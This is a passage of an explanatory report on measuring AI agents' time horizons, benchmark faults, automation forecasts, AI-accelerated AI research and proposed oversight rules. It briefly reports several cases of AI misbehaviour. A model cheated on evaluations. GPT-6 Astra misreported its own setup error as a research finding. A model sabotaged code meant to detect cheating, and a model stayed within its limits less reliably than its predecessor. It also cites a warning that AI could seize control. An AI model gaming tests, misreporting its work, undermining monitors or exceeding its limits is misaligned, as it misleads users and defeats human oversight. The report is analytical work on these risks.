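1. Time people. METR hires professionals with about five years' experience, who attempt the task as quickly as they can with roughly the same instructions and tools as the agents. The length of the task is the geometric mean of the successful attempts. If two people take one hour and four hours, the length is two hours (the square root of 1 × 4). For the 29% of tasks without usable times, METR relies on an expert's estimate.
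2. Run the agent on every task, usually six to eight times, and record each attempt as a pass or a failure.
3. Fit a curve that relates the agent's chance of success to the length of the task.

The curve has this formula:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*b*)

Here *t* is the human time, *h* is the 50% horizon (the value of *t* at which the agent's chance of success is one half), and *b* is the slope, which sets how quickly that chance falls as tasks get longer. METR chooses the *h* and *b* that best fit the agent's passes and failures. It gives less weight to each task in a large family of similar tasks, so that twenty versions of one job don't dominate the result.

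Solving the formula for *t* gives the horizon at any other success rate:

*t* = *h* × (1/P − 1)^(1/*b*)

Suppose a model has a 50% horizon of 8 hours and a slope of 1. At 80% success, 1/0.8 − 1 is 0.25, so the horizon is 2 hours. At 99%, it is 8 hours divided by 99, or about 5 minutes. A gentler slope makes the drop much steeper:

| Success rate | Horizon with slope 1 | Horizon with slope 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
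| 50% | 8 hours | 8 hours |
| 80% | 2 hours | 48 minutes |
| 90% | 53 minutes | 12 minutes |
| 99% | 5 minutes | 14 seconds |

The column for slope 0.6 is closer to recent results. Claude Opus 4.6 had a 50% horizon of about 12 hours and an 80% horizon of just over one hour, which corresponds to a slope of about 0.6. The 99% horizons in the bottom row are calculated, not measured. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons because measuring them would require many more very short tasks, and a few broken tasks could change the result. Still, the 50% horizon is of little use to a company that wants to use an agent's work without checking it.

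### What an eight-hour horizon means

The horizon describes how hard a task is, so an eight-hour horizon doesn't mean that the agent runs for eight hours. Agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. An agent can also run for days and fail, or spend days on many small jobs. METR counts 1,000 one-hour math problems as a one-hour task done 1,000 times, because a thousand people could do them at once. What METR means by a long task is more like debugging a complex system, where each fix reveals a new problem.

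A 50% success rate can combine tasks a model passes every time with tasks it fails every time. GPT-5 had a time horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. Of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it always passed about a third, always failed another third, and had mixed results on the rest. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) found the same pattern across 26 models. In 83% of cases, all of a model's attempts at a task had the same result, compared with about 60% expected if the attempts were independent.

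Retrying therefore helps less than a 50% success rate suggests. If every attempt independently had a 50% chance of success, at least one of three attempts would succeed 87.5% of the time. If instead a third of tasks always succeed, a third always fail and the rest have a 50% chance on each attempt, the figure is about 63%.

### The November 2026 update

GPT-4's horizon was about 4 minutes. By early 2026, the best models were near the limit of what METR's task suite could measure, which made their horizons hard to estimate. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports an estimate of 12 hours for Opus 4.6, with a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, doesn't take the 12-hour estimate literally. In May, METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. Cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol then made the estimates even harder to interpret.

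METR addresses this problem in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) with new tasks, some that take people far longer and others that are more open-ended. It estimates that the time horizon doubles every 3.6 months (95% interval 2.1 to 4.9 months), compared with about 7 months in its first estimate, which covered 2019 to 2025.

A doubling time of *d* months means growth of 2^(12/*d*) in a year, so small differences in *d* have large effects:

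| Doubling time | Growth in one year | An 8-hour horizon one year later |
|---|---|---|
| 2.1 months | About 52 times | About 420 hours |
| 3.6 months | About 10 times | About 80 hours |
| 4.9 months | About 5.5 times | About 44 hours |

METR's naive extrapolation reaches 200 hours, or five 40-hour weeks, in July 2027. At the same rate, the figure for November 2026, eight months earlier, would be about 43 hours. Starting from there, the two ends of the interval would give roughly 130 and 600 hours in July 2027.

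Even this range assumes that the starting point is right and that growth continues at a steady rate. The extrapolation also applies only to tasks like the ones METR uses. Two hundred hours is well within the range of task lengths in SWE-Marathon, where somewhat older models failed most of their attempts. Some forecasts of automation still depend heavily on this trend.

Models did worse on METR's tasks that required judgment and had slow or unclear feedback. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes two such tasks. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, none of which METR's staff considered useful. In the other, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

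Both tasks have more in common with choosing a design or deciding which feature to build than with fixing a bug. Reinforcement learning works best when a program can check the result quickly, so agents may improve more slowly at this kind of work than at METR's coding tasks.

### How much the estimates depend on the method

Long tasks are the most informative for measuring a strong model, but the older suite had few of them. Of its 228 tasks, 31 took people 8 hours or more. METR had timed people on five of those, and the times for the other 26 were estimates.

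In March 2026, METR tested how far reasonable changes to the analysis would move its results. Opus 4.6, then the top model, was the most sensitive:

| Analysis | 50% horizon for Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|
| Standard method | 12 hours |
| Count every attempt at tasks under 15 minutes as a success | 9 hours |
| Leave out the tasks that are public | 7.2 hours |
| Treat tasks longer than 8 hours as 8-hour tasks | 10 to 11 hours |
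| Correct for errors in the human times | About 8 hours, but possibly 5 to 12 |

In the second result, a better record counterintuitively gives a shorter 50% horizon. The curve can only account for the model's occasional failures on very easy tasks by having a gentler slope, which also raises the predicted success rate on long tasks. Without those failures, the curve is steeper, so the 50% horizon falls from 12 hours to 9, but the 80% horizon almost doubles to over 2 hours.

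Most of the drop when public tasks are excluded comes from five machine-learning tasks on which Opus 4.6 did very well. Anthropic told METR that it hadn't trained the model on any of the public tasks. The more likely explanation is that Opus 4.6 is good at this type of work, and that a handful of tasks can change the estimate by hours.

Errors in the human times also tend to inflate the longest horizons. METR estimates that 80% of individual human attempts fall within a factor of about three of a task's true length. Many tasks that appear to take 20 hours will be 10-hour tasks that were timed with a slow person or estimated too high.

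These alternatives mostly fall within METR's very wide published interval. METR considers the choice of tasks a larger source of uncertainty than the choice of curve. The interval reflects only part of that uncertainty, because resampling the existing tasks can't show how a model would do on types of work the suite leaves out.

The growth rate is more reliable than the horizons. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) added the uncertainty in human times to METR's analysis. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, while a systematic error in the human times could change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Accounting for failed human attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%.

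If every human completion time is twice as long as it should be, every time horizon is too, and the growth rate from one model to the next stays the same. But an error that affects long tasks more than short ones would change the growth rate. This could happen if METR assigned its strongest people to the hardest tasks, but ErnestScribbler couldn't test for that with the public data.

### Equal steps in time may not be equally hard

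METR's formula assumes that every tenfold increase in human time makes a task harder by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian tested this in October 2026 with data from the older suite. They used item-response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates each question's difficulty and each student's ability at the same time. They treated METR's 228 tasks as the questions and the 26 models as the students.

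Nguyen and Fithian found that difficulty hardly rose with task length between 2 and 30 minutes, but rose fairly steadily outside that range. A model therefore needs to improve much less to go from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one than from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Allowing for the flat stretch gave better predictions on tasks they had held back, mainly for older models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes.

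In their reanalysis, Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute METR's exponential trend. When they plotted their rescaled estimates of each model's ability, the result almost matched METR's chart. METR's numbers may therefore track general ability on these tasks quite well, even where they are inaccurate as lengths of time.

The finding matters for the best current models mostly because of what could happen on longer tasks. No task in the older suite took more than 30 hours, and nobody knows whether difficulty keeps rising at the same rate beyond that. If difficulty levels off again between 50 and 200 hours, models could reach METR's extrapolated figure early with only a modest gain in ability. If it rises steeply instead, they would reach the figure later, even if they kept improving as fast as before.

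### When the tests are wrong

All of these calculations also depend on correct scoring. OpenAI audited 138 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified and found material faults in 82 of them (59.4%). Faults are probably less common in the other 362, because OpenAI chose to audit tasks that gave a leading model trouble.

But those 82 tasks alone make up 16% of the benchmark. If none of them accepted a correct fix, a model that fixed every bug correctly would score at most 84%. We can't calculate the true limit exactly, because some faults make a task harder to pass but not impossible. Still, a gap of a few points between two models near the top of this benchmark is weak evidence that one is better at fixing bugs.

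Time horizons have the same weakness. A single faulty test can matter a good deal among 31 long tasks, though it has little effect among a hundred short ones. Long tasks are also harder to audit, since a reviewer may need days to check whether a correct solution would pass.

### Clean tasks and daily work

METR writes tasks that people and agents can do without prior knowledge of the project. This makes the comparison fair, but it means the human times are those of a newcomer. Suppose a contractor needs eight hours to add the CSV export, and a developer who knows the invoice application needs two. By METR's method, this is an eight-hour task, but an agent that completes it saves the company only two hours of the developer's time.

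Daily work also tends to have vaguer goals and involve more people. METR found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and much worse when it scored their work as a whole instead of with an automatic test. The maintainers applied this broader kind of standard and would have rejected about half of the AI fixes that passed SWE-bench's tests. In some other fields, how long a task takes people is a poor guide to whether models can do it. Nguyen and Fithian cite research that found only a weak relationship between the two for video understanding and for a broad range of economically relevant tasks.

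Measurements inside AI companies avoid some of these problems because they use the companies' own work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the success rate of agents working without help on internal tasks that take two to four hours rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. This average combines types of work with very different success rates. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved checking on training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks for inference, the software that runs a trained model.

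A success rate of 46% puts OpenAI's internal 50% horizon at around three hours, far below the 43 hours implied by METR's trend. The growth rate is closer to METR's. Using METR's formula with a slope of 1 and a typical task of three hours, the two success rates correspond to horizons of about 0.9 and 2.6 hours. The horizon therefore doubles every 4.6 months, near the slow end of METR's interval. This estimate is rough because it uses only two data points, and a slope below 1 would imply faster growth.

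In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) draws a less favorable conclusion from the same data. Naam calculates that, at 80% success, horizons extrapolated from METR's work are 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam also finds that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the extrapolations predict.

The exact ratios are doubtful, because the long horizons in this comparison are estimates from models' scores on another index rather than direct measurements by METR. Horizons at 80% success also depend heavily on the choice of curve, but METR's tests of that choice changed them by a factor of two at most, which leaves most of a 33-fold gap unexplained. Some of the rest probably comes from context, since OpenAI's researchers know their own systems and METR's contractors start without that knowledge.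 The remainder is a good reason not to read METR's horizons as the length of job a company can hand over.

Epoch AI holds models to a still stricter standard, that of its own employees. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) gave six models tasks that Epoch's staff do regularly, such as planning research projects and designing graphics, and scored the results with the criteria they would apply to a colleague. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra came first in October, meeting 65% of the criteria on average. Their successors, Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, also fell short of the employee standard in Hong's November test.

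A model that scores 65% may not be able to do 65% of the job, because the criteria it misses may be the hardest ones and a person still has to find and repair the faults. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the output limit so low that 22% of the runs couldn't return an answer. It then reported those failures as a finding about the models it was testing, which would have misled an employee who used the result without checking the setup.

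The models did better on clearly defined work, including coding and data analysis, than on work that required judgment, consistent with METR's findings. Epoch's test covers much more than software, so it can't show how close agents are to replacing a programmer. It may also understate progress over time. Hong and colleagues removed a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable chart on the first try, and Epoch now partly automates that work. If Epoch keeps removing tasks once models can do them, scores could stay below 100% even as agents take over more of the organization's work.

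## Forecasts of how far automation will go

Agents do better at work that a program can check than at work that needs judgment. Forecasters disagree about how long that gap will last, how fast companies will reorganize around agents, and what happens if agents take over AI research itself. Most forecasts resemble one of these trajectories:

| Trajectory | What it assumes | What would count against it |
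|---|---|---|
| Agents stay under close human direction | Decisions that tests can't settle still need people, and organizations change slowly | Companies stop reviewing most changes, and failures don't rise |
| Software production becomes largely automatic within set rules | Teams can estimate the risk of a change, and automatic checks can replace most human review | Failures rise when people stop reviewing changes that were rated safe |
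| Agents automate AI research, so better models arrive faster | Each model speeds up the work that produces the next one | Progress returns to its old pace while AI companies hand more research to agents |

More than one forecast can come true at once. A bank might have people approve every change to its payment system while an AI company lets agents run most of its experiments.

### Close human direction

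Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expect AI to keep improving quickly and call it transformative. But they think how fast people and organizations change will limit AI's effects more than AI's abilities will. One of their examples is medicine, where AI may well find drugs faster but clinical trials still take years.

Kapoor and colleagues don't make a forecast for software, but their argument easily applies to it. The CSV export took ten days, seven of which were spent on work other than coding. The researchers also treat a bottleneck as something to study and improve, so their view doesn't imply that people will direct every agent forever. A company that found a safe way to shorten those seven days would be doing what they recommend.

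Kapoor and colleagues base their evidence on agents' ability on CRUX, a project that gives agents long, messy tasks without a simple test of success. In its first results on open-ended AI research, expert reviewers clearly rejected the leading agents' papers. The researchers plan to repeat the exercise with newer models. If reviewers began to accept the papers, the case for close direction would be weaker.

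Human review could also decline without agents earning more trust. Many agent-written pull requests in popular repositories already have no recorded review, and a team with a long queue may stop checking changes for lack of time.

In *Takeoff speeds rule everything around me*, Cotra (2026) suspects that many people who worry little about AI expect very capable systems soon but think those systems will take a long time to transform the physical world. Two people can therefore agree on when agents will be able to run a software project but disagree by decades on when AI will transform the physical world.

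### Automatic production within rules

Bhati describes four stages of delegation, which have no dates because predictions tied to particular years are brittle:

| Stage | Status | What agents do |
|---|---|---|
| H0 | Documented | Write changes and tests and open pull requests, while people decide what to merge |
| H1 | Emerging | Work with permissions that depend on risk, while people approve high-risk changes |
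| H2 | Experimental | Work in teams for several days, merge changes within a risk limit and repair their own failures |
| H3 | Open research problem | Run the whole lifecycle continuously within a company's policies, including rollbacks |

At H3, a customer's request for a CSV export could become a released feature without anyone reading the code. People would still write the policies, such as a rule that no download may skip the permission check. Bhati presents this "software factory" as a research goal and doesn't predict that companies will reach it. It would need agents that can reliably combine planning, checking, releasing and repairing software, and researchers mostly test those abilities separately.

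A central system would decide how much freedom AI gets on each task. Bhati suggests choosing the plan with the highest expected value after subtracting its cost, the expected loss from failures, and the human attention it uses.

Suppose 2% of changes fail without human review, and a $50 review cuts this to 0.5%. If a failure costs $500, skipping the review costs an average of $10 per change and reviewing costs $52.50, so the system should merge the change automatically. If a failure costs $100,000, as it might for the code that splits bills, skipping the review costs an average of $2,000 and reviewing costs $550, so a person should review the change.

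This calculation depends on accurate failure rates. A company can estimate them from thousands of past changes, but the estimates may stop applying when it switches to a new model. The change can be sudden, as when OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Astra stayed within limits less well than an earlier version. The rates of rare, expensive failures are the hardest to estimate because even a large company may have seen only a few.

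### Developers' jobs

Under either of these trajectories, developers spend less time writing code and more on requirements, design and checking. How many developers companies employ also depends on demand for software. If each developer could issue 30% more releases and demand stayed the same, companies could manage with 23% fewer developers (1 − 1/1.3), but if cheaper software also raised demand by 30%, they would need as many as they do now.

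The best causal evidence concerns junior staff and comes from comparing similar firms rather than from experiments. Lichtinger and Hosseini (2025), in *Generative AI as Seniority-Biased Technological Change*, used résumés and job postings from 285,000 US firms. They counted a firm as an adopter if it had advertised for someone to integrate generative AI into its work. From early 2023, junior employment at adopters fell relative to other firms, mainly because of slower hiring rather than dismissals, while senior employment kept rising.

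*Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025) found a similar pattern in US payroll records. By July 2025, employment of software developers aged 22 to 25 had fallen nearly 20% from its peak in late 2022. Across the occupations most exposed to AI, employment of workers that age fell 13% relative to less exposed occupations, after controlling for firm-wide shocks.

Neither study proves that AI caused the decline. Firms that advertise for AI specialists may have been planning to change their staffing anyway, and technology companies had hired heavily during the pandemic before interest rates rose. *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2025) linked surveys of Danish workers in 11 occupations, including software development, to official records and ruled out average effects on pay or hours larger than 1%. But an average over workers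 of all ages can hide a fall in junior hiring, and the study covers only the first two years after ChatGPT's release.

AI has therefore probably reduced entry-level hiring at some US firms, but its effect on the total number of developers is unclear. All three studies predate the rapid growth in agents' pull requests during 2026. A lasting fall in junior hiring would leave companies that rely on human review short of experienced reviewers in ten years, because reviewers learn to judge code by working on it.

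### Agents that speed up AI research

AI researchers write a great deal of code to train models, run experiments and measure results, and agents can do a growing share of this work. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* provides the most direct evidence of how much this speeds up AI progress.

Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that a METR team worked at Anthropic from August 12 to October 29. The team, equivalent to about two and a half full-time people, held around 15 interviews and studied internal data on benchmarks, computing, staffing and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free tokens for the analysis.

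The main measure is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark scores into one number. METR compared its growth since October 2025 with the earlier rate:

| Analysis | Growth relative to the earlier rate |
|---|---|
| Main estimate | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Range across other reasonable methods | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| With models from all developers included | 1.4 times |
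| METR's overall judgment for well-specified tasks | About 2 times, though 1.3 or 3 wouldn't surprise it |

Anthropic progressed at 1.9 times its earlier rate, making almost as much progress in one year as it previously would have in two. The figure is lower when all developers are included, and METR offers two explanations. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its later growth. Or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models, which would make the comparison misleading.

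METR guesses, with substantial uncertainty, that AI causes perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. Other factors probably mattered more in late 2025. If 80% is right and progress is about twice as fast overall, it would be 1.2 times as fast without AI's help, so AI multiplies the pace by about 1.7 (2 / 1.2). *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR is confident that faster growth in the computing power used to train models doesn't explain the acceleration.

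Outsiders can't check much of this. METR could share its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying the details could help other AI developers move faster. METR adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. The public benchmark analysis supports some acceleration, but anyone who accepts the 80% figure is relying largely on METR's judgment.

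In August, Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research, but not yet by a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the private version, Anthropic put its central estimate just below two and considered it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated 1.97 using one indicator in that version.

Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, disputes the 80%. Researchers need computing power to test their ideas as well as to train the final model, and a company whose researchers become more productive has good reason to buy more of it. Tadepalli uses a model in which

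software progress ∝ (research labor)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45

In this model, four times as much research compute speeds up progress by a factor of 1.87 with no change in labor. After allowing for such growth, Tadepalli puts AI's share of the acceleration below half. The objection is serious because ruling out training compute doesn't rule out research compute. But Tadepalli infers the growth from Anthropic's incentives. And if Anthropic bought the extra computers because AI had made its researchers more productive, AI still indirectly caused the resulting progress.

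### How much faster the researchers must be

If AI doubles the pace of progress, it must speed up the researchers by more than a factor of two. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains why in three steps:

1. Models improve through more training compute and through better methods. If compute keeps growing at its old rate, methods have to make up the whole difference. Where the two used to contribute equally, methods must improve three times as fast to double the total. Cotra uses a range of two to three.
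2. Better methods require both labor and experiments. If the two matter equally and the number of experiments stays the same, labor has to rise by the square of the gain, or four to nine times.
3. Faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner, so the required gain keeps growing. Cotra's rough guess for today is ten times.

Anthropic's staff informally report a gain of about 12 times, but developers have often overestimated how much AI helps them. Kwa (2026) estimated a smaller gain from second-quarter data. Anthropic's contributors were merging eight times as much code per day as in 2021 to 2024, which under standard economic models implies that coding agents had more than doubled researchers' output. This estimate assumes the newer code is as good and as concise as the old. Some of Kwa's colleagues at METR disagree with the conclusion.

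Cotra's calculation is also sensitive to its inputs. If progress is only 1.4 times as fast, methods that used to contribute half of it must improve 1.8 times as fast. Squaring 1.8 gives about 3.2, well below ten.

### Early automation and runaway progress

A large speedup in AI research won't necessarily keep growing. Tom Davidson, who studies the effects of automating AI research, separates the question of whether AI can do the research from the question of whether progress would then keep accelerating. In *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, Eth and Davidson (2025) explain that better AI supplies more research labor, but further improvements become harder to find, so progress keeps accelerating only if the labor grows faster than the difficulty.

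Suppose AI does all the research, its ability doubles in 12 months, and each doubling also doubles the research labor available. If each doubling takes 1.7 times as much work as the last, progress speeds up, with the next doubling taking 10.2 months (12 × 1.7 / 2) and the one after that 8.7. If each takes 2.5 times as much work, progress slows down even though AI does all the research, with the next doubling taking 15 months and the one after that almost 19.

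Eth and Davidson think the available evidence suggests that the feedback could overcome rising difficulty. METR's finding of a doubled pace doesn't settle whether it would, because early automation could produce the same increase in either case. METR also found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. But Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks, the part of the report most relevant to this question.

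Full automation also needs a testable definition. In *Six milestones for AI automation*, Cotra (2026) suggests counting research as fully automated if dismissing all technical staff at the leading company would slow its progress by less than 25%. At a much earlier milestone, called adequacy, AI can make some progress without people, however slowly.

### The forecast for 2027

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, is known for *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI automates coding and then AI research during that year. In the group's new forecast, *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 unless companies or governments deliberately slow down. AI reaches this level when a company would choose AI researchers alone over a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI. Before METR's report, Daniel Kokotajlo,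 who expected this soonest, gave a 50% chance that it would happen before 2029. The forecasters also give a 35% to 65% chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually every task before 2028.

METR's estimate prompted the change. Lifland and colleagues calculate that a 1.7x speedup from AI is five months ahead of the scenario in *AI 2027*. They published quickly and say their modeling may contain errors, but they doubt these would change the conclusion.

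The group has also changed its methods. It used to rely on METR's time horizon, which now doubles every 3.6 months. But Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, point out that nobody knows what time horizon, if any, would mean that AI could automate a software engineer's job. They now prefer to extrapolate how much AI speeds up engineers at AI companies. They assume that the gain above 1 doubles at regular intervals, so a speedup of 1.5 times would become 2, then 3, then 5. This speedup is closer to what matters, but harder to measure than performance on a fixed set of tasks.

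Some past forecasts have predicted too much progress and others too little. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found in February that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the pace in the AI 2027 scenario, a figure Lifland and Kokotajlo later revised to 75%. Cotra predicted in January that the longest time horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of 2026, but decided by March that this was much too low. According to Mowshowitz, the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

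The forecast for 2027 depends on a single company's acceleration, which may be 1.4 times or less, continuing to increase. It also depends on agents getting better at research whose results are hard to check, where CRUX found them weak. An early date is plausible, but the group's confidence seems high given evidence that is one month old and mostly redacted.

### Oversight of systems that help build their successors

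Faster research leaves less time to check each model. METR's assessment took eleven weeks. If Anthropic's pace of progress has doubled, its models advanced as far in that time as they used to in 22 weeks. People could keep up by having agents do more of the checking, but those agents need oversight themselves. An agent that helps build its successor may write the training tasks, safety tests and monitoring code, and a flaw in any of them could carry over to the next model. In one Anthropic experiment, a model that had learned to cheat sometimes sabotaged code for detecting cheating.

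Companies' own warning systems may also react late. Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for "dramatic acceleration", which is met when progress is twice as fast as the best sustained rate before AI contributed much, and AI is plausibly the cause. Cotra thinks Anthropic has already met this threshold, and reports that the company told investors it "may imminently meet" it. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but finds it plausible that the models had already crossed an early warning threshold. In May, METR had also accepted Anthropic's conclusion that risk was very low, but found the company's evidence inadequate to support it.

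In November 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. The legislation would require risk assessments and outside testing, place evaluators inside AI companies, and let the government block risky training. A company that develops a much stronger model would have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using it to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause.

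The 90-day wait would be about as long as METR's assessment of Anthropic, so it could give evaluators time for a serious examination. How much it slowed research would depend on how often much stronger models arrive. The company would have about a month to use each model to develop the next if they came every four months, and nine months if they came once a year. It could keep using its older models during the wait, so research would slow but not stop.

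Some critics of the proposal want less regulation, and others want more. Axios reports that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called it "regulatory capture", meaning rules that serve the companies they are supposed to restrain. Large companies can afford evaluators and delays more easily than new competitors can. The objection is weaker against the wait, which would apply only to companies that already have a much stronger model.

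Some safety researchers consider a three-month wait far too short. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Paul Christiano, a longtime AI safety researcher, warned that AI systems could take control from people within 6 to 12 months. Christiano wants a pause until alignment and security have improved considerably. A fixed wait ends on schedule even if the evaluators have not found a way to make the model safe, although under Amodei's plan the government could still block further training.

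The rule would also be hard to write. A company could release several slightly stronger models and argue that none was "much stronger" than the last. Regulators would have to decide whether an agent that fixes a bug in a training program is helping to build the next model. Lorica raises the same problem of what counts as AI-driven self-improvement. Tadepalli instead favors limits on research compute, which may be easier to measure than an agent's contributions. Such limits would also slow research unrelated to agents, including work on safety.

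Kapoor and colleagues object to the emphasis on slowing AI down. They accept that a slower pace can provide more time, but expect highly capable models to remain widely available. They think the most neglected defense is society's ability to withstand misuse and accidents. For software, that would include faster patching and reliable backups, which would help whether better models arrive in three months or three years.
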